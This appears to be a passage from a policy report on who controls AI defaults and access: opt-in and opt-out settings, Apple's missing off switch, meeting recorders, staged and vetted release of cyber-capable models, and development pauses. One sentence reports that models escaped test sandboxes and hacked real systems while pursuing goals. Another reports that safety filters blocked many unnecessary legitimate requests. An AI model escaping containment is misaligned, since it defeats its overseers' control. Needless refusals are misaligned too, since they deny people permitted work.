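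An agent can usually take reversible actions without asking permission. It can finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, so the user can see how they relate and review one set of edits instead of approving thirty separately. This works poorly for actions that take effect outside the user's own files before she sees them.

This evidence supports Anthropic's February advice to policymakers not to require human approval for every action. The company has an obvious interest in that advice, but its later experiment gives good reason to think such a rule would lead people to approve many actions with little checking. An employer or regulator that wants real oversight would do better to ask whether people catch mistakes than whether they approved each action.

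No study has established how many questions a day are too many. The limit will depend on the work and the person, but an organisation can measure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If people miss the planted errors, the organisation can ask fewer questions, improve the prompts, or give people breaks and rotate the task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

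At the accounting firm, Dana's assistant could send routine confirmations to colleagues after an automated check and ask her only about messages that give a client a tax figure. If that left her six of the day's sixty drafts to review, each could show the figure beside its source document. To test whether she checks the figures, the firm could occasionally put a wrong one in a draft that the system will not send. If Dana approves it, six drafts may still be too many to check carefully, or the source document may be too hard to read.

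## Who decides when an AI system is active?

Other people usually decide whether an employee can use an AI email assistant, although she decides how carefully to read its drafts. The vendor chooses where to sell the assistant, the maker of her computer may build it in or leave it out, and the IT department turns it on or off for the staff. She can choose only from the options they leave available. The assistant then determines, for each email, whether to write a draft.

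| Who decides | What they can set | Can anyone further down undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the system is available, whether it starts on or off, and whether it has an off switch | They can change a default, but they generally can't supply a missing system or a missing switch. |
| Maker of the device or platform | What comes installed, and which button or search box opens it | Often, if the maker allows it |
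| Employer's administrator | Whether staff may use the system, and within what limits | Staff usually can't lift a ban, but they can often decline what the administrator allows. |
| User | Whether it is on for her, and when to call on it | The system works within her settings, which may leave it a lot of room. |
| The system | Whether to act on a particular occasion | Nobody is further down, so a correction depends on the user noticing. |

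### Bans and permissions

When a developer withholds an AI system, no one else can turn it on. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that a new version of its voice assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union with that year's software. An employer in Lyon, for example, can't turn it on for the staff's iPhones, even if the staff want it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said that regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting rival assistants. EU customers would still get Siri AI on Macs.

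Apple is both the developer and the device maker, but these are often different companies. *Imposing AI* notes that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones come with Google's Gemini built in, and that a long press on the power button opens it. This makes Gemini easier to reach than a rival that the owner has to download, though she can choose not to open it.

According to Adobe's *Turn off generative AI features*, the AI features in Adobe Acrobat, a program for reading and editing PDFs, are on by default, but both users and administrators can turn them off. A user does this by closing her documents, opening the "Generative AI" page in the preferences and unticking a box. An administrator can revoke access for a whole team or organisation, which an earlier version of Adobe's instructions said to do by contacting customer support. In a forum thread, *Disabling AI features in Adobe Acrobat Reader enterprise-wide*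 (2025), someone who had tested a Windows registry setting reported that it removes the "Generative AI" page from the preferences, so employees at a firm that uses it would be unable to change the setting there themselves.

Dana can therefore use Acrobat's AI only if her firm allows it, and even then she can refuse it. Microsoft likewise lets either the user or the administrator block a feature called Recall, but with the opposite defaults.

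### Recall: off until two people agree

Recall saves snapshots of a computer's screen so that users can later search for something they saw. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new line of PCs and planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers objected that an intruder could get a searchable record of almost everything the owner had done on the computer. On 7 June 2024, before the launch, Microsoft made Recall opt-in. It then postponed the release, and Recall did not reach the general public until April 2025.

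Recall is still opt-in. Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* explains that users can turn on snapshots in the settings or agree to them when they first open Recall. On computers that an employer or school manages, Recall is absent until an administrator allows it. Even then, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, the administrator can't start saving snapshots on a user's behalf. Administrators can limit how long the computer keeps snapshots, and Microsoft says that users can't change that limit. Administrators can also exclude particular apps, and users can add to that list but apparently can't shorten it.

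Defaults compound when an administrator and a user both have to decide. Suppose one in five administrators changes the vendor's setting, and one in five users does so when given the choice. The feature would then be on for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of employees under Acrobat's opt-out defaults and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% under Recall's opt-in defaults. If only the user had to decide, the shares would be 80% and 20%. Adding an administrator therefore removes a fifth of Acrobat's users and four fifths of Recall's. Some of those excluded from Recall would have liked it but work for firms where nobody has considered it.

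### The missing switch in macOS 27

Apple has moved in the opposite direction from Microsoft. It turned Apple Intelligence on by default in January 2025, but device owners could still disable it with one switch (MacRumors, *macOS Sequoia 15.3 and iOS 18.3 Enable Apple Intelligence Automatically*, 2025). Test versions of Apple's new software in June 2026 lacked that switch. Tsai (2026) observed in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* that people once had to opt into the feature but now seemed unable to opt out.

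Complaints grew when Apple released macOS 27 in September. On 22 September the blogger David Bushell wrote that the upgrade had turned on features even though he had earlier switched off "Apple Intelligence & Siri".

Apple's own instructions support the main complaint, that no single switch turns off all the AI features. Users can still turn off Siri AI or go back to "Siri Classic", turn off summaries of messages, emails and notifications one by one, and restrict some features through Screen Time, a set of usage and parental controls. Heer (2026), in *Apple*, compared the instructions with those for the two previous versions and found that Apple had removed the general control but added finer controls for individual features.

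Bushell's post also wrongly claimed that an Apple Intelligence feature had been sending personal data from the Mac every 15 minutes. The setting controls a report that shows the owner what Apple Intelligence has already sent, and turning it off does not reduce what the Mac sends. Tsai (2026), in *I Said No and Apple Said Yes*, added this correction a day after quoting the claim, but maintained that the missing switch was the real issue.

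Turning off Apple Intelligence features doesn't remove the AI models from the disk. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026), the Mac downloads a model automatically after the upgrade, and the owner can't prevent this. Heer's Mac had about 18 GB of models, which would fill 7% of the 256 GB drive in Apple's cheapest computers.

The disagreement is partly about what Apple Intelligence is. The writer John Gruber suggested in June that asking for a switch to turn it off everywhere was like asking for one to turn off Spotlight, the Mac's built-in search. Tsai replied that owners can turn off Spotlight, and that this is good. The comparison is also weaker for an organisation whose rules forbid AI, because it may need to show that the software is absent. In October Gruber reported that some such institutions were refusing to install macOS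 27, which also stops them from buying new Macs that require it.

Administrators have more control than ordinary owners, but not full control. In the developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, an Apple product manager said that organisations can turn off individual features but can't limit Apple Intelligence to features that run entirely on the device.

Apple had not restored the switch by early October. MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026) described a free program, RemoveMacAI, that disables Apple Intelligence, deletes the models and stops the Mac from downloading them again. It does this partly with a configuration profile, a file that IT departments use to manage staff computers. Mac owners can therefore still turn Apple Intelligence off by acting as their own administrators, but few are likely to know this or be comfortable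 doing it.

### Steering people who could say no

A developer that lets users turn AI off can still influence how often they use it. *Imposing AI* draws on 90 screenshots and descriptions, collected over four months starting in September 2024, from 53 apps and programs that existed before generative AI.

The researchers group the designs under two strategies. One promotes AI features over older ones by making them more prominent, giving them a privileged place, interfering with other uses or imposing AI by default. AI features take up nearly a third of the toolbar in Notion, a note-taking app. Snapchat's AI chat stays above conversations with friends, and users can't remove it. In WhatsApp, the box for finding contacts and conversations now also leads to Meta's AI assistant. The other strategy shapes how people see AI, for example by presenting it as magic or as a helpful assistant. The researchers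 argue that this hides the technology's weaknesses and the repeated attempts that a good result can take.

Changing how a search box works can be more effective at getting people to use AI than adding a prominent button, because people press the same keys as before and get something different. A reviewer quoted by Tsai complained that in the June test version of Apple's phone software, pressing enter in the phone's search now made Siri write a response, and reaching an ordinary web search took several taps.

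*Imposing AI* shows that these designs exist in many well-known products, but not how common they are. The researchers found examples in apps they used and through friends, colleagues and followers on Mastodon, a social network. They did not measure whether the designs increased use. They object mainly on environmental grounds, so they criticise some designs that a user might find convenient. They do not claim that companies intend harm.

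### Starting without a request

Some systems can act without a click each time. With a **scheduled task**, the user makes one decision that covers many later occasions. If Dana asks for a summary of unpaid invoices every Monday at eight, the system will produce one while she is on holiday, and perhaps after she has left the firm. An **unprompted suggestion** appears when the system estimates that the user would welcome help, as with LookOut, a scheduling assistant from the 1990s. A **continuously running system** has no separate occasions to approve, so the user mainly decides whether to start it and when to stop it.

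Adobe lists "smart suggestions" among the generative AI features that are on by default, so Acrobat can offer help nobody asked for until the user opts out. Microsoft keeps Recall's snapshots off until the user agrees to them, after which Recall takes them without asking each time. The difference makes sense because an unwanted suggestion is a distraction, while weeks of unwanted snapshots may include passwords, medical letters and private messages.

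Consent to a continuous system can also go out of date. Someone who turned on Recall to keep track of a research project may have forgotten about it by the time she applies for another job on the same computer. Neither opt-in nor opt-out solves this, because both apply only when the system starts. An end date would solve it. If a task stops after three months unless someone renews it, it will turn off for people who forget about it, though some useful tasks will also stop unnoticed.

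The system also makes choices after a person has asked for something, as ChatGPT's router did.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

People who can choose how much to hand over to an AI do not necessarily choose what works best. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, who did not know one another's values. On her turn, a player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and each player kept any value she had gained.

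Everyone played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- The **Advisor** suggested an offer, and the player decided whether to use it.
- The **Coach** commented on an offer that the player had drafted.
- The **Delegate** acted for the player.

On any turn, players could also ignore the AI and play by themselves. The same AI, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, filled all three roles, so any difference between the games should come from the role. When the AI played alone, it traded better than people did.

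In the trading game, 44% of players preferred the Advisor and 19% preferred the Delegate, but groups' total gains rose significantly only in games with the Delegate. In every role, the AI's offers created more value than people's own offers. But players with the Advisor or the Coach often changed, overrode or ignored the AI's suggestions, and ended up trading much as they would have without help. Zhu and colleagues call this a human filter. In this game, a company that made the most popular role its default would have picked one with no detectable benefit to the group.

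The evidence that delegating helped the individual player is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive. Delegating more clearly benefited others. When one player used the Delegate, the gains of players trading without help rose by 21.6%, because the Delegate made better offers available to everyone.

The preference for the Advisor may still be sensible outside the laboratory. The game had a single score, and the AI was better than people at raising it. In a real negotiation, Dana might reject a profitable offer because it would offend an old client or break a promise that the AI has no information about. She would also bear the consequences of a bad deal, which is a reason to make the final decision herself until she knows how good the AI is. But the experiment suggests that keeping the final decision can lead to worse results when the AI is better at the task and the goal is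 easy to measure.

### People who hold no switch

People often have no part in someone else's decision to use AI, and they do not always gain from it. In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator that let people mention a public Instagram account and create AI images from its photos. *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* (Dent, 2026) reported on 9 July that Meta had included every public account automatically. Account holders could opt out, but *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that some had found the setting back on after they turned it off.

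Actors, their union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA objected to the automatic inclusion (Stan, 2026, *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*), as did Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after introducing it. The company said that it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" (quoted in AdNews, 2026, *Meta muzzles Muse*).

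The setting gave control to the account holder, so a person who appeared in a friend's holiday photos had no setting to turn off. The dispute also ended quickly because some of those affected were famous and well organised, which is rarely true of people affected by an ordinary office tool.

A client who emails Dana a confidential letter, for example, can't decide whether she opens it in Acrobat with the AI features on. Adobe says that turning them off prevents the AI from processing documents, but Dana and her firm control that setting. Recall may similarly save a snapshot of a message from someone who would never have agreed to it, and only Dana or her administrator can exclude the messaging app.

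Meeting assistants, which record and summarise conversations, are especially hard to opt out of. Suppose Dana would rather not be recorded, and she meets seven other people, each with a 10% chance of bringing an assistant. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them records her is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If assistants were on by default and each person's chance of bringing one rose to 60%, her chance of being recorded would be 99.8%. Dana's own setting doesn't change either figure. She can object or leave, but both are awkward in front of a client or a manager, so her silence is weak evidence that she agrees.

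Requiring everyone's agreement would give Dana a real choice, but it would also let any one person deny the others a transcript. If each of the eight people independently agreed nine times out of ten, all of them would agree only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A person who relies on a transcript because of poor hearing would then go without one at most meetings. A product could reduce the conflict by leaving out the contributions of anyone who declines, if it can reliably tell the speakers apart.

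### When an agent meets a default

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) found that preselected options can influence AI agents. Someone who sends an agent to shop for her might not expect this, since an agent doesn't get bored or forget to look at the alternatives.

In an experiment adapted from an earlier one on people, 3,600 agents shopped in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent picked one product from each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Some agents saw an ordinary shop, some saw a default option, and others saw a cue about what other people choose. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with step-by-step reasoning either switched off or set high. An even split would put 100 agents in each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of shop.

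Both the default and the social cue changed what the agents chose. More reasoning weakened the effect of the default, mainly in each company's larger model, and strengthened the effect of the social cue, mainly in the smaller one. Paying for more reasoning may therefore make a user's agent less likely to choose a preselected product but more easily swayed by a "bestseller" label.

Two of the main reasons people keep default settings are that changing them takes effort and that they forget to do it. These reasons do not apply to an AI agent in the same way. An agent may instead treat a preselected option as a recommendation, or reproduce patterns of human choice from its training data, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

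Delegation thus gives a web page's designer some influence over a choice the user may never see. Dana can limit this influence by telling the agent which brand, quantity and maximum price she wants before it opens the shop. Defaults affect people less when they state a preference first, and doing so may well help an agent too. It will help less when she has no preference and wants the agent to choose for her.

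## When should a powerful system be hard to reach, and do barriers work?

If an office email assistant goes wrong, the firm and its clients bear most of the damage. But with a model that can find unknown security flaws in widely used software, one user could harm millions of people who have never heard of it. It may make sense to make access to such a model difficult, so that some people never get to use it and others have to wait. A ten-second pause before an answer, by contrast, is meant to make the user think.

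### What small obstacles do

Scott Alexander's *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009) begins with internet censorship in China, which Alexander easily got around during a short visit. Alexander suggests that the government tolerates such workarounds because a little inconvenience is enough to discourage casual browsing, and most people who persist already distrust the government. Companies benefit from the same tendency when they sell an $800 television with a $200 rebate, because many buyers never send in the form.

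Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* (2025) builds on Alexander's post with a scale of friction from 0 to 6. At level 0 something happens automatically or by default, at level 1 it is legal and easy, and at level 2 it is available but annoying. Levels 3 to 5 run from legal trouble to a worldwide effort to stop it, and level 6 is physical impossibility. Mowshowitz thinks most friction is bad because it wastes time and leaves useful things undone. The main exception in the post is sports betting, which recently moved from level 2 to level 1 in the United States. Advertising was suddenly everywhere, and participation rose sharply. Mowshowitz would not ban sports betting but would require people to place bets in person.

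On this scale, Mowshowitz would put ordinary AI use at level 1 unless it creates catastrophic risks, and the development of frontier models that might kill everyone at level 2. He wants governments to be able to move that development to level 3 or 4 at very short notice.

Small obstacles mostly stop people who were not very determined. Suppose 10,000 people might misuse a model, and 100 of them are determined to. If a registration form puts off 90% of the casual ones and 10% of the determined ones, the number who misuse the model falls by 89%. But if each determined person would do 1,000 times as much damage as a casual one, the total damage falls by only 17%. A mild barrier therefore protects much better against people who make cruel pictures on a whim than against criminal gangs.

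Barriers matter more as models become more capable, because a capable model can supply the skill that a casual attacker lacks. If someone with a grudge and no training could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, barriers that put off casual users would prevent far more harm than they do today.

Barriers also create records. A person who has given a verified name knows that the company can trace misuse back to her, and the name gives investigators a lead. Some records come from the terms of use. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, says that using the model requires the company to keep data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

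The third benefit is time. If the people who maintain important software get a model before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix flaws first.

AI may weaken paperwork barriers. Mowshowitz gives the example of software jobs, where applying used to be tedious enough that employers could consider every applicant. Now that AI can write applications, employers get too many to read. A long form asking why someone needs a dangerous model would probably fail in the same way. Checks that require more than a written answer, such as verifying the applicant's identity or getting confirmation from her employer, should stay effective longer.

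### From a price to no release

| Barrier | What a person must do | Who is mostly kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Price and usage limits | Pay, or wait for a new allowance | Casual users and people with little money |
| Account and identity checks | Give details that the company can verify | People who want to stay anonymous |
| Vetted access | Show who she is or what she needs the system for | People who cannot prove a legitimate purpose, including many who have one |
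| Staged release | Wait | Everyone outside the first group, for a time |
| No release | Nothing she can do will help | Everyone except the developer and those it invites in |

Price is the weakest barrier against serious misuse. Fable 5.2 costs developers $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, so a task that uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $24. That amount will deter a bored teenager more than a gang that hopes to extort thousands. Mowshowitz still prefers charges to most other friction, because someone receives the money, whereas nobody benefits from an hour spent on a form.

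Staged release became a public issue with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had published a replica of the full model.

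Critics could point out that the feared harm did not occur and that outsiders took only six months to match a model OpenAI withheld for nine. Defenders could answer that the delay had few downsides and that nobody knew in February how people would use the model. Both arguments are fair, but the lack of harm is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and by the end anyone could download its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. After that, OpenAI could neither withdraw the model nor see what people did with it. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane described an alternative called "structured access". The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely, usually through a cloud service. The developer has to limit what users can do with the model and prevent them from removing those limits by modifying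 or copying it. If it succeeds, it can later tighten the rules, close an account or give different users different permissions.

### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic offers the same model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can make it available to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Customers who do not apply therefore get the version with stronger safeguards by default.

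When Fable's safeguards flag a question, most Claude applications send it to a less capable model rather than refuse it. Cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5. This resembles ChatGPT's router, but Anthropic's system is designed to give some questions a weaker model.

The arrangement grew out of a staged release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too disruptive for any existing safeguards, and only a handful of organisations could use it. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards.

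Developers check who users are because a request often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. A filter that uses only the request has to treat both people the same way.

Such a filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cybersecurity requests is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 malicious and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it flags are legitimate. A stricter filter would flag even more legitimate requests. Developers can relax the filter for people whose purpose they have vetted and keep it strict for everyone else.

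OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access programme in February 2026. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

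In November, OpenAI restricted initial access to its newest model more tightly, releasing it first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds security flaws, confirms that attackers could exploit them and develops fixes. OpenAI had also trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. This matters because vetting users does not control what an agent does once they start it.

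Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. In October, the company expanded its vetting program for security professionals, whose teams can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, depending on their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic can therefore give a company that only tests its own website less access than it gives one that studies attacks on power stations.

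These safeguards seem to make little difference to most users. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards surely hinder people who work in the restricted fields more, though Anthropic is trying to reduce this. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

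### Holding a model back

Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks more capable models require. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

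Restricting public access does not reduce risks inside the company. CyberScoop notes that in summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others turned out to have escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented these incidents.

Amodei also announced an experimental delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei sees this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

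A company that waits 14 days to use a new model can still do research with its previous one, so it loses less than 14 days of progress. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken *w* / *s* days with the new model, so it falls behind by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. With a 14-day wait, it loses 4.7 days if the new model is one and a half times as fast, and 9.3 days if it is three times as fast. The loss therefore grows as AI speeds up AI research, which is when people most need time to check what they have built.

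The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of such waits with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates for how much later two milestones would arrive, with wide uncertainty around them:

| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
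|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A company that applied the wait only to major new models would lose less time.

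Anthropic has separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime, but suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much slowing down is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly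 as practice for longer ones.

The usefulness of the wait also depends on what the company does with it. Two weeks is enough for many tests, but if a test finds a problem, Anthropic itself decides whether to go ahead. Amodei's proposed legislation would let a qualified government agency extend the wait substantially, which would take part of that decision away from the company.

### Getting round a ban

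The best-known study of a sudden barrier to an AI product examines Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment. They collected the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere, so that a slow week for programmers everywhere would not count as an effect of the ban.

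Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a significant increase in the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions. They conclude that people quickly found ways around the ban, but that doing so briefly disrupted their work.

The recovery may also have come partly from developers switching to a different assistant or going back to working as they had a few months earlier. A later version of the paper, which covers more than 36,000 users and measures the quality of their code, reports more mixed effects. For a short time, less experienced users in Italy produced more and better code than they otherwise would have, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% drop is therefore a poor guide to how much developers in general depended on ChatGPT.

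Professional developers also had more reason than most people to get around the ban. Someone who used ChatGPT twice a month for recipes may well have gone without it until May, and data on code would not include her. So the study fits Alexander's argument that small obstacles stop casual users but only briefly delay people who badly want something.

The ban also gave OpenAI a reason to make the kind of changes the authority had wanted, even though people could get round it. Before ChatGPT returned at the end of April, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users, made its privacy information easier to find and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.

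### Unapproved use at work

Employees often break their employers' restrictions on AI, too. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025, and almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Some had put sensitive company information into free public tools. In a survey of British employees that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week.

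Restrictions may have reduced use despite these figures, since nobody knows how many employees would have used the same tools without them. "Unapproved" can also mean that the employer has never considered whether to allow the tool. Microsoft also sells the kind of approved assistant that its survey suggests employers need.

When Microsoft's survey asked people why they used unapproved AI tools, 41% said they were used to them from their personal lives, and 28% said their employer did not offer an approved one. Buying staff an approved assistant would remove only the second reason. If it is slower or requires a manager's signature, many people will stay with the chatbot they know.

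Mowshowitz argues that an option's difficulty relative to its alternatives is often what matters, so a rule should not make the orderly, visible option harder to use than the disorderly one. The accounting firm's application form would violate this principle, because a free chatbot on Dana's phone requires no form.

A firm can still restrict the few uses that would do real harm. For example, it could let everyone use an approved assistant without filling out a form, and require permission only to connect it to the payroll system. Dana would have little reason to look for an alternative, and the firm could check the requests that matter because there would be few of them.

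### Models that anyone can download

Vetting works only while the developer controls the model. Users can run their own copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. The developer then can't monitor their requests or cut off their access, and they can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. When OpenAI introduced Trusted Access in February 2026, it expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

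How long a barrier lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If the gap stays about the same, access controls on the best American models will keep a given capability out of general circulation for months, not years.

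A head start of a few months could still make a large difference if defenders use it well. Suppose the organisations with early access can find and fix 20% of the remaining serious flaws in their software every month. They will have fixed 49% after three months, 74% after six and 93% after twelve. The first months help most, so even a short head start prevents many later attacks. But it gives no benefit if the early users do nothing, or if customers don't install the fixes.

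The benefit also depends on the type of danger. In software security, attackers and defenders use the same skills, so a lead of several months is valuable while it lasts. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is harder to deal with, because a vaccine or a new system for detecting outbreaks can take years to develop, and a six-month barrier might end before the defences are ready. This is a reason to start on the defences early, and perhaps to try to persuade developers not to publish the weights of such a model.

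Barriers on the leading models can help even if similar models will soon be free to download, as long as waiting hurts attackers or defenders use the delay. Both are true in software security, where defenders fix flaws every week. Some friction also remains after the weights are public, because running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a cloud company willing to rent it. This will deter casual users more than well-funded ones.

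### Defenders without access

Vetting keeps out honest people as well as attackers. The developer and blogger O’Shei (2026) notes in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were using OpenAI's model, while many independent open-source maintainers cannot afford that kind of access. Large companies depend on these maintainers' code, and attackers can search it for flaws with whatever tools they have.

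In the example of fixing 20% of flaws a month, suppose the organisations with early access maintain the software that contains 60% of all serious flaws. After six months they have fixed 74% of their own share, which is 44% of the total. Of the flaws that remain, 72% are in software whose maintainers never had access. A longer delay would not help these maintainers unless someone fixed their code for them or gave them access.

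O'Shei writes that, before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI demonstrated an automated system that found and patched hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system. In February, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for defensive work and invited applications from teams with a record of fixing open-source software. The credits would help established teams most, since a volunteer who maintains a small but important program may have no such record and no time to apply.

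A developer could admit many more people, but each approval adds some risk. If 1 in 10,000 approved users would misuse the model, the chance that at least one of 5,000 users does so is 39%. With 100,000 users, about ten would misuse it. Offering different levels of access reduces the tradeoff between wider access and misuse, because a volunteer can get help checking her own code without getting the power to attack someone else's.

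### The power of those who decide

Restricting a powerful model also gives an advantage to those who have access. A drug company with access to Mythos can ask it biology questions that Fable passes to a weaker model, while a start-up waiting for approval cannot. The developer decides who qualifies, and it may supply or compete with the applicants. Its own staff usually have the least restricted access.

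Governments can influence these decisions too. In June 2026, Anthropic restored some organisations' access to Mythos after getting permission from the US government (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Government involvement may make misuse less likely, but it also means an organisation could lose a tool for political reasons.

Supporters of vetting can reply that open access also shifts power, since it favours whoever is most willing to attack. Developers could also be more accountable gatekeepers by publishing their criteria, giving reasons when they turn someone down and letting an outside body hear appeals. CyberScoop reports that, for models the public can't use, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to its employees'. Amodei wants the law to require this of all frontier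 companies. He would also let the government block releases, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

Evaluators can tell the public about risks, but they don't remove the advantage that early users gain. Early access would be less likely to become a permanent privilege if, every three months, the developer had to either admit more users or justify the restriction again.

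### Governments that fall behind

Friction can also weaken the institutions that are supposed to supervise AI. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US federal government was adopting AI more slowly than the private sector. If the gap grows, officials may be unable to respond to serious dangers from AI, and democratic oversight may fall behind the companies it is meant to check. Forethought also warned that a government that delays adoption may rush it during a crisis, when there is least time to test the systems.

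Much of this friction comes from the government's own rules on buying software and approving its security, so a developer cannot remove it alone. Agencies should also keep some of it. Forethought itself warned that hasty adoption could put unsafe systems in important roles or give outsiders a way to influence the government's decisions. A tax office that lets an unreliable agent change people's records could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

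An agency can avoid both problems by matching the barrier to the task. Staff could start using an approved assistant for public documents within weeks, while a system that decides on benefits would still need months of testing. The agency would then have people who know what the tools can do before it has to decide in an emergency.

Regulators must also be able to test a model to check a company's statement that it is safe to release. A staged release that begins with banks and software companies may not reach regulators until later, but developers could include them in the first group. Early access would do regulators little good without enough computing power and staff who already use such models in their daily work.

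## What does the law require of defaults, off switches and choice of assistant?

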